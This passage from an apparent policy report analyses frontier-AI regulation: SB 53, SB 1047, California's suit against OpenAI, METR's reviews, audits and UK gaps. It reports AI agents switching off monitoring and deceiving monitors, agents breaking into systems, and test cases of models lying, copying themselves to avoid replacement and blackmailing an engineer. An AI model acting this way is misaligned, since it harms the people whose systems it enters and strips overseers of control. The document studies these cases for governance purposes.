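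Several proposals would widen the duty. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 that August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November, a state report recommended broader incident reporting, mandatory independent testing at every stage of a model's development, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). All of these would need new legislation.

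### California's suit against OpenAI

Because SB 53 had not produced a report, officials had to ask for information themselves. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement wrongly states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model behind the attack. Members of Congress also demanded records, with little success.

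California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes his two main claims. He says OpenAI deceived the public with its promises about safety and security. He also says it created a public nuisance by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the risky practices.

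The complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior", which resembles SB 53's deception trigger. It also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That incident may fit the trigger better than the Hugging Face attack because it seems to have happened in ordinary internal use. OpenAI would still have to report the incident only if the agents had used deception and the incident showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI reported it to Cal OES, the public would not know.

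OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, and said it had strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet tested the state's allegations, but the state could have brought its deception and public nuisance claims without SB 53. Bonta also complained that OpenAI's lack of transparency had left the extent of its violations unknown, ten months after the transparency law took effect.

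### Employees who raise concerns

An employee can report a danger that a company has overlooked or decided not to report. SB 53 protects safety staff who make reports to regulators or to the company, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. Staff reports to the state are confidential. From 2027, the Attorney General must publish a yearly summary of these reports without names.

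LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps. Outside evaluators have no protection from retaliation, so a company could end an evaluator's contract after an unwelcome report. An employee who warns of a danger to the public must connect it to a catastrophic risk, which has a high threshold of harm. It is also unclear what the state will do with a report.

The threshold is a particular problem for early warnings. If an OpenAI employee had reported the agents' messages to the state in May, the employee would have had to explain how messages between agents in a test could lead to mass casualties, when nobody yet knew that they would lead even to a break-in. Protecting reports about weak monitoring or unexplained behaviour would help more and would not require the employee to predict a disaster.

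### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is the clearest example of what an outside check can add. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour was low, and supported this with several kinds of claims.

| Type of reason | What Anthropic claimed |
|---|---|
| Limited ability | The models are unlikely to be able to do serious harm without being noticed |
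| Good behaviour | Known misbehaviour would do little harm, and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is very unlikely |
| Safeguards | Monitoring, security and human review would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved in known ways or only in certain situations |
| Completeness | The company has considered the important ways in which harm could happen |

Anthropic was less confident in its safeguards against a model with severe, general misalignment that the company had failed to detect. It considered them only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

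Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

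The reviewers' reasons matter more than their agreement, because a conclusion that rests on a model's limited ability becomes weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic would eventually have to show that its models behave well or that its safeguards work, and the reviewers found these parts of its case least convincing.

The reviewers had seen the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The overall estimate remained low, but someone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much and had no way to know it.

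The review was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's own document and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. It suggested changes, and the reviewers made minor ones but kept their conclusions. Reviewers may still write more cautiously when they know a company can veto their report, although there is no sign that this happened here.

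### Embedded assessors

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees have. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In mid-November, OpenAI made similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works on agreed topics and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

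METR's other work in 2026 shows how much such terms matter. Redactions removed little of importance from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could also publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

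| Outside check | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot study of four companies, February and March | Non-public information from each company | No important redactions beyond those METR noted |
| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack, August | Transcripts from 18 days | OpenAI could remove confidential information |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
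| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | The internal report and extensive other data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much the same as employees | No veto, narrow redactions |
| Four organisations at OpenAI | Agreed topics | Redactions and requests for delay |

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. But the redactions stop other experts from checking METR's judgement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR on a question where well-informed people could disagree.

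METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on outside access, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

An embedded assessor can publish a warning but cannot make a company act on it. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company described its monitoring as strong after its assessors had found it weak, the Attorney General could use the assessors' findings as evidence.

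### Audit duties in the states

California lawmakers have repeatedly proposed AI audits and then dropped them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of whether large developers had followed their own safety plans, with the results going to the Attorney General. Lawmakers also removed similar requirements from draft bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. The Assembly committee suggests a more practical obstacle, the lack of a framework for determining who could carry out audits, by what standards, and how auditors would remain independent. Both explanations may be right. The committee took its explanation from a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups described the AI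 auditing sector as "virtually non-existent".

The groups wrote that letter to oppose AB 1405, a bill to register auditors and set minimum standards for their work. The Chamber later opposed SB 813, a companion bill to create auditing standards, unless lawmakers amended it. Newsom signed both bills in 2026, but neither requires frontier developers to have an audit.

New York's RAISE Act probably lost its audit duty because the negotiators brought the law close to California's, which by then had none.

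Illinois acted later, when the politics had changed. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported its bill, and Anthropic was by then calling for compulsory testing and audits. The law also gives companies and auditors until 2028 to prepare. Its auditors check a company's records and controls, much as accountants and security auditors already do. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal is more demanding, because it would require evaluators to test the models directly.

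Neither schedule fits the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and its successor ten weeks later. With independent tests every four months, a model could be released and replaced without ever being tested. Requiring a test of each new model before staff start using it would avoid this, but would need more evaluators. Under a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would assess twice a year both whether a company had followed the law and whether its precautions were adequate.

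### Too few auditors

The business groups are right that there are few qualified auditors. METR has assessed both Anthropic and OpenAI, and experts are few enough that they often move between companies, government and research. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another Cal OES, and an adviser to the project OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but make independence harder to guarantee.

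Auditors are scarce partly because audits have not been mandatory, and few organisations will train people for work that no client has to buy. Funding is starting to arrive. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on the companies they assess. Even with funding, evaluators need time to gain experience, which is a good argument for phasing in an audit requirement, as Illinois has done.

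### Standards without consensus

Auditors also need standards to measure a company against. SB 813, as the Assembly committee described it in July 2026, creates a commission to write standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for best practice. The Chamber objected that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise for every use of AI, and that it was unclear whether companies would have to follow the standards in practice. In response, the committee suggested working groups and the state's normal rulemaking procedure.

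The lack of an agreed scientific standard matters less for a compliance audit, because auditors can measure the company against the law and its own plan. They can check whether a company held a required review without knowing how dangerous its model is. Judging whether the review was good enough is much harder. If a law required that judgment before experts had agreed on methods, auditors could write confident reports with little evidence to support them.

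### Access and confidential data

An outside check is limited by what the checker can examine. When METR and Redwood Research staff investigated the Hugging Face attack, they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how serious its security failures were, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. As a result, their report could explain only the agents' behaviour. The Illinois law addresses this problem by giving auditors a right to all the materials they reasonably need.

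An auditor with full access can still miss rare events. If ten of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained evidence of a break-in, an auditor who read a random million would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore depend on the company's own searches, which can also miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed the set containing the fourth incident. An auditor would do better to test the search, for example by planting known incidents and counting how many the search finds.

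Companies also worry that outsiders will leak or lose their secrets. The risk is real. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and they later probed its public systems for weaknesses, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. Having assessors work on the company's premises and computers reduces this risk. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years. An auditor with access to both versions could tell the state whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusions.

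## How legislators and critics have linked threats to rules

California has the fullest public record of how legislators reasoned about catastrophic AI risk. The fight over SB 1047 in 2024 and the passage of SB 53 a year later produced letters, committee papers and a veto message. Participants wrote mostly about whether AI makes mass-casualty harm more likely and what regulation would cost, and much less about whether safety plans, tests and audits prevent such harm.

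### The arguments over SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the legislature had passed it by early September. The table sorts the main arguments by the five claims that must be true for evidence to justify a rule.

| Claim | Supporters | Opponents | Governor Newsom's veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm can happen | Yes: new pathogens, attacks on power grids and banks | Little dispute | Accepted |
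| AI makes it more likely or larger | Developers and experts had warned of it | "Little scientific evidence" | Accepted, with a call for more analysis |
| The method acts on the path to harm | Tests would find dangerous abilities before release | Rules should target misuse, or the physical tools for making weapons | Not discussed |
| The method works | Leading companies had already promised to run the tests | Nobody had agreed on how to test | Assumed |
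| The rule reaches the right developers at a tolerable cost | It covered only the most expensive models | It would harm open-source work and research | It missed small models and burdened harmless uses |

Wiener's evidence for the threat came mainly from developers and experts. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified help with weapons as a possible danger of their models, and the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt expected models to be able to create new pathogens soon. A company's warning about its own product deserves some weight, though it can also advertise the product's power. These warnings and forecasts don't measure how much a model helps, and the controlled studies available at the time had found no statistically significant benefit from using one.

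Wiener defended the method by pointing out that the leading companies had already promised, at the White House and in Seoul, to test their models. The bill would have made those promises binding. The promises are good evidence that the largest developers could afford the tests, but not that the tests work. When critics objected that there were no standards for such tests, Wiener replied that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

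Anthropic gave the bill cautious support after legislators adopted some of its amendments. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) quotes the company's forecast that serious misuse might be possible in "as little as 1-3 years". The forecast has been more accurate for hacking than for biology. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into several organisations' systems without human direction, but there was no public evidence that a model had enabled anyone to make a biological weapon.

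The 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it required no licence or government permission before training. Bengio also approved of the bill letting developers design the tests. This flexibility limits the harm a mistaken rule can do, but it also makes it easier for a developer to comply without becoming any safer.

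### Objections to the threat and to the method

The most detailed criticism came from Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives. Her letter to Wiener of 7 August 2024 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) contains two separate arguments.

Lofgren questioned the threat itself. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models, citing a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on openly released models. By contrast, she saw ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. This accurately described the harm people had observed by 2024. But a lack of past catastrophes is weak evidence about new models, and better evidence of other harms does not make the catastrophic risk small. California could also legislate on both kinds of harm. In the month before his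 veto, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI.

Her other argument, about the method, was stronger because it would hold even if the threat were real. Developers had no standardised evaluations to confirm that a system could cause "critical harm", yet the bill tied liability to unfinished guidance. Legislators eased this problem by replacing an early draft's requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a requirement in the final bill that they take "reasonable care". Developers could hardly give a convincing assurance without a conclusive test, but they can still take care.

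Lofgren also warned that developers would stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off. She conceded that the risks of open models might justify such precautions, but thought the current evidence suggested that they did not. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, had just advised the government to monitor open models rather than restrict them.

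Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom on 15 August. Four days later, after legislators had amended the bill, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that it still lacked an "evidentiary basis". They argued that attacks with weapons should be prevented through federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They added that California's restrictions on open models would not stop someone from releasing a model in another state.

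The argument about physical tools is persuasive for biological weapons. But Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "robust controls" already existed for many of the physical threats, although many DNA suppliers still did not screen orders. Physical controls also do nothing about cyberattacks or loss of control over AI. The point about other states was only partly right. SB 1047 applied to companies that did business in California, wherever they were based, so a large company could not have escaped it just by moving, though a developer with no business in the state could have avoided it.

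The two members supported SB 1047's whistleblower protections and public reporting requirements, which they thought would show the "true risks" of frontier systems. They opposed the bill as a whole because they thought the evidence for it was too weak, but they accepted the kind of duty on which legislators later based SB 53.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, focused on the bill's effects on research. CalChamber (2024), the news service of a business group that opposed the bill, quotes her warning that limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Students learn by studying open models, and universities have far less data and computing power than large companies. Kohler notes that Li was reportedly also developing an AI start-up. Her warning about research could be correct regardless of how dangerous the models were.

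Other opponents wanted to regulate how people use AI instead of how companies develop it. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024) calls the focus on development the bill's "fundamental problem". Laws against misuse can deter a fraudster who fears prison, but they are less likely to deter someone planning mass murder, and they do not apply to an AI agent that attacks a company without being told to.

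According to Kohler, the two sides disagreed about whether frontier models may pose catastrophic risk, whether the federal government would act in time, and whether regulating misuse would be a better approach. This list is a fair summary of the debate, and it does not include whether the bill's tests, plans and audits would work.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed with Wiener about the threat, disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he would not accept a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

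Newsom did not define the phrase. The most natural reading is a study of how models' abilities are changing, which would let a law apply to the models that are becoming dangerous. Such a study would help show how much AI adds to a threat and which developers to cover. It would not show whether a safety plan or an audit prevents harm, so a bill could satisfy his request and still require a method that does not work.

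Some of Newsom's specific objections imply a broader law and others a narrower one. He argued that small, specialised models may be just as dangerous as large ones, which implies that the law should cover more models. But he also objected to applying strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, which implies that it should cover fewer uses. Newsom also wanted the law to consider whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data. Those criteria would suit software that helps run a hospital, but not the threat of a model helping someone make a weapon, which can happen in an ordinary conversation.

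Newsom described the federal government's AI Safety Institute as working "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same words Lofgren had used in her August letter. Newsom may have borrowed her language, but he did not share her view of the threat. She still praised the veto, saying in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data".

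### The evidence cited for SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked Li to lead the group that wrote the California Report, along with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li, a leading critic of SB 1047, therefore helped write the advice that its successor drew on. Wiener introduced both bills, and the State Senate passed an early version of the second by 37 votes to 0.

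The best record of the legislature's reasoning is an analysis that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) prepared for a hearing on 16 July. It reviews the threats one by one and reprints letters from both sides.

| Threat | Evidence the committee cited | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The first *International AI Safety Report* | Survey of research |
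| Biological weapons | A one-hour classroom exercise at MIT | Demonstration without a comparison group |
| Chemical weapons | A drug-design model that generated 40,000 toxic molecules | Demonstration on a computer |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | None | None |
| Loss of control | A program that exploited a video game, and four tests in which models deceived, cheated or blackmailed | Mostly staged experiments |

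The committee presented weaker evidence on biology than it could have. It left out the two controlled studies from 2024, whose results were reassuring, and made little use of newer evidence for concern. OpenAI had warned in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but the committee quoted this warning only later in its analysis, as a reason to make companies disclose their capability thresholds.

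The loss-of-control examples are vivid. GPT-4 tried to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA and claimed to be a person with impaired vision. A model due to be replaced copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. Models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent, and Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer who was about to replace it. The committee acknowledged that all this had happened in research settings, that the evidence was limited and that experts disagreed considerably. This was a fair account of the research in 2025, a year before agents attacked real companies.

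The committee also wrote several paragraphs about propaganda, chatbots posing as people on Reddit, and the dominance of a few large companies. None of these counts as a catastrophic risk under the bill. They may have made legislators more worried about AI in general, but they are not reasons for a rule about weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

### Marginal risk in the bill's definition

The California Report advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk. The privacy committee quoted this advice and wrote that the bill defined catastrophic risk "to that end". But the definition before the committee only set a minimum size of harm and listed dangerous capabilities. A harm can be large even if AI adds nothing to the risk of it, since an attacker could also cause it with a search engine and a textbook.

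The committee linked the threats to the rules by arguing that each capability on the list would previously have required expert knowledge. It wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, whereas a frontier model could guide a user in manufacturing "a previously unknown pathogen". It cited no study for this claim, and the MIT exercise concerned known viruses.

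The California Chamber of Commerce and three other trade associations objected that the definition did not focus on the risks unique to advanced AI. They complained that it covered any ability to "assist in a cyberattack", which ordinary software also has. They asked for exceptions for publicly available information and for cases where a model's contribution was not material. They also objected to counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" as well as from a single incident.

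The enacted law matches these requests on all four points. It has both exceptions, covers only single incidents, and counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The two exceptions brought the law closer to the marginal-risk test that the California Report had recommended. The other two changes have less to do with marginal risk, since a model can add a great deal to the attacks they exclude.

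### From a threat to a duty

After describing the threats, the privacy committee justified most of the bill's duties by quoting the California Report. The report gives reasons why transparency should help, but the committee often treated those reasons as proof that the duties would work.

The committee wrote that safety plans would ensure that large developers "maintain a baseline standard of safety practices", but it noted elsewhere in the same analysis that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for the plans.

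The committee wanted the plans to state capability thresholds, partly because thresholds were already "ubiquitous" in the industry. This suggests that developers could easily meet the requirement, but it is not evidence that the requirement would reduce risk. The committee's better reason was that outside experts could test models against the same thresholds to check whether a developer's report was accurate. To do this well, they would need a version of the model without safeguards, but the bill gave independent researchers no right to one.

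The committee relied on the tobacco industry's history of concealment to support requiring developers to publish reports with each new model. A duty to disclose directly addresses concealment, but it helps much less when a developer has not found the danger, as when OpenAI failed to notice what its agents were doing in July 2026.

The committee made a stronger claim for audits than the report it cited. The California Report says that independent assessment of the energy industry "could have empowered policymakers to make more thoughtful decisions" about climate change. According to the committee, the report had noted that independent audits "could have altered the trajectory of the climate crisis". But better-informed policymakers might still have done nothing. The bill also called for a different kind of audit, which would have checked whether a developer had followed its own safety plan.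 A similar audit of an oil company would have checked whether it had kept its environmental promises, and might never have uncovered its research on global warming.

The committee reasoned more carefully about incident reports. The draft gave developers 15 days to tell the Attorney General about any incident. The committee asked whether that was fast enough in an emergency and whether the Attorney General was the right person to respond. It decided the police could act faster, and added a 24-hour deadline for warning an appropriate authority of imminent danger. This connects the duty to report to a specific step at which someone could prevent harm.

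The committee also wrote that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", a problem that many other participants overlooked. The break-ins of 2026 later confirmed that serious incidents can happen during testing. But for this problem the committee included only a duty to publish assessments of internal use, on a schedule that each developer would set.

### What the legislature kept

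According to AlgeriaTech's *Three Laws, Three Philosophies*, Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. By the time he signed it, legislators had removed or weakened several provisions that Wiener and the committee had agreed on in July.

| Subject | Committee's version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds in the safety plan | Required | Required |
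| Warning of imminent danger | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| A model first crossing one of the developer's thresholds | Developer must report it to the state | No report |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if somebody is hurt or killed |
| Ability to shut models down | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No disclosure |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
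| Revenue above which developers need a safety plan | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest fine | $10 million for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations | $1 million per violation |

Most of the duties to describe precautions survived, but several that would have helped outsiders check those precautions were dropped. The requirement to report crossed thresholds was a particular loss because it would have placed almost no burden on developers and given the state an early warning based on the developer's own definition of danger. It would probably have obliged OpenAI to tell the state when its Astra model passed a critical threshold for hacking in 2026.

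### New York and Illinois

In other states, public explanations for changes to the bills focus more on the burden on companies than on evidence about AI. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader AI bills because they considered them too onerous for the industry, and that lawmakers came back with narrower ones. New York's RAISE Act fits this pattern, as it became much weaker in negotiations with Governor Hochul. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* infers from the final law that regulators care less about dictating how companies achieve safety than about making them show publicly that they have considered the risks.

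States also cited one another. California's privacy committee supported its proposal for audits partly by pointing to New York's bill, which it said required audits. Neither state's final law requires them. When another legislature adopts a rule, that suggests the rule is politically possible, but it is not evidence that the rule works, especially when neither legislature has tried it.

Illinois broke the pattern by requiring yearly audits, which begin in 2028. It was the first state to require audits, yet Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* describes them as "rapidly becoming the state-level standard". The results should eventually show whether auditors find problems that companies have missed. CSIS makes a broader case for this kind of experiment, describing the states as laboratories trying out different approaches to AI law, but comparing those approaches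 will be informative only if somebody measures the results.

### Ten gaps in British law

British parliamentarians have focused on more immediate harms. In 2024, a House of Lords committee called the government's "apocalyptic concerns" about AI exaggerated and urged it to concentrate on nearer risks such as cyberattacks and child sexual exploitation, according to ITPro's *The UK government's AI goals are being stifled by 'apocalyptic concerns'*. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) calls for legislation because of harm that people already suffer, including sexualised deepfakes and profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities.

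The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which wrote *Guardrails for growth*, began its inquiry with the accidents of 2026. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), it held a hearing on 13 October to question former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four leading companies, and then the AI Security Institute and government officials. Five weeks later, the committee published a list of ten gaps in British law, only some of which would be closed by a law like California's SB 53.

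| Gap in British law | What SB 53 does about it |
|---|---|
| Definition of harms and acceptable risks | Defines the harms; companies decide what risk is acceptable |
| Legal powers for access to models | Nothing |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Leaves it to companies |
| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Requires plans and reports on internal use |
| Safety evidence before release | Requires published summaries |
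| Compulsory incident reports | Requires them for a narrow set of incidents |
| Power to stop a model | Nothing |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Nothing |
| Liability and redress | Allows the state to seek fines |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Protects safety staff |

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee links these gaps to economic growth. It argues that Britain will benefit from AI only if people trust it enough to use it, and that agents breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems have damaged that trust. This argument does not depend on how likely a catastrophe is. But it would also justify a measure that reassures people without making AI safer, so evidence that each method works is still necessary.

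The first gap the committee identified, the lack of a definition of acceptable risk, affects several of the others. An official with the power to stop a model needs to know how much risk is acceptable, and so does an evaluator judging a company's safety evidence. The American state laws define how large a catastrophe must be, but not what probability of one is acceptable.

### Evidence in public comments

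Lawmakers and officials also get evidence from the people who write to them. Tran and colleagues studied comments to US federal agencies, including only those on the 40 AI proposals and requests for information to which an agency later responded, for example with guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. Removing attachments shorter than two pages and duplicates from mass campaigns left 2,664.

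They used a language model to extract citations from the comments, along with each commenter's name and organisation where official records lacked them. They then sorted the cited sources into research, law, government documents and other websites. Compared with comments they had labelled by hand, the model found about 90% of the sentences that cited a source, and about 82% of the sentences it extracted were correct. It missed about a third of commenters' organisations.

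The researchers found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and that the cited research was split almost equally between peer-reviewed articles and preprints (papers released before peer review). Every kind of commenter cited its own work, but a small group of organisations accounted for more than half of these self-citations.

Tran and colleagues relate this to the distinction between experts who act as issue advocates, using evidence to argue for a particular policy, and those who act as honest brokers, using it to widen the range of options. Counting citations cannot fully separate the two roles, because an advocate can cite a great deal of research chosen entirely from one side.

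Supplying evidence also doesn't guarantee influence. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules that found about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. If businesses cite less evidence but have more influence, that influence probably comes from something other than the research they cite.

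The study covers federal agencies, but the letters on SB 53 suggest that citations can be just as selective in state legislatures. The bill's supporters quoted the California Report to show that SB 53 followed its advice, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the same report to show that the bill departed from it. Neither letter cites an experiment on whether safety plans or incident reports reduce harm.

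### Disclosure and its critics

The resulting laws rely mainly on disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such rules fit a preference for markets more easily than bans or licences do, because companies still choose their own precautions.

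The privacy committee quoted the California Report's market argument. If companies must publish their safety measures and outsiders verify them, poor practice becomes visible and attracts scrutiny. Companies then compete to be safer, in a "race to the top". They may also face less legal liability, because they can show that they followed good practice.

This argument works best for harms that fall on customers. A hospital that buys an AI system has good reason to avoid one that gives bad medical advice. The victims of a biological attack would mostly be people who never bought anything from the developer, so customers have less reason to pay for protection against it. Investors and insurers might care more if they expected the developer to be liable for the damage. The argument also depends on outsiders verifying the claims, which California's law does not require.

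Some critics want the government to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* acknowledges that catastrophic effects were "still theoretical" when it was written, but argues that the capabilities, especially in hacking, were already real. It proposes compulsory vetting before release, as for other products that affect health and safety. Brookings proposes licences based on independent audits, with standards set by a neutral technical agency. Both proposals address the weakness of voluntary verification, but Lofgren's objection from 2024 applies to them. A licensing body needs tests that can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one, and experts have still not agreed on any.

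Other critics consider even disclosure rules to be based on speculation. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told California's privacy committee that SB 53 would make developers prepare for hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable harms, and it singled out the evasion of human control as "highly abstract". That description was easier to defend in July 2025 than it is now. The group also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, but the version of the bill before the committee did not contain one. The R Street Institute includes New York's RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten", a list of what it considers the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

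A different objection is that no single government can reach all the relevant developers. In *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin (2026) distinguishes rules on how people use AI within a country from rules on developing the most capable models. He considers rules on use broadly feasible, but thinks structural constraints weaken traditional regulation of development. California can require a company that does business in the state to publish a safety plan, but it has little power over a foreign developer that does no business there and releases its model's weights.
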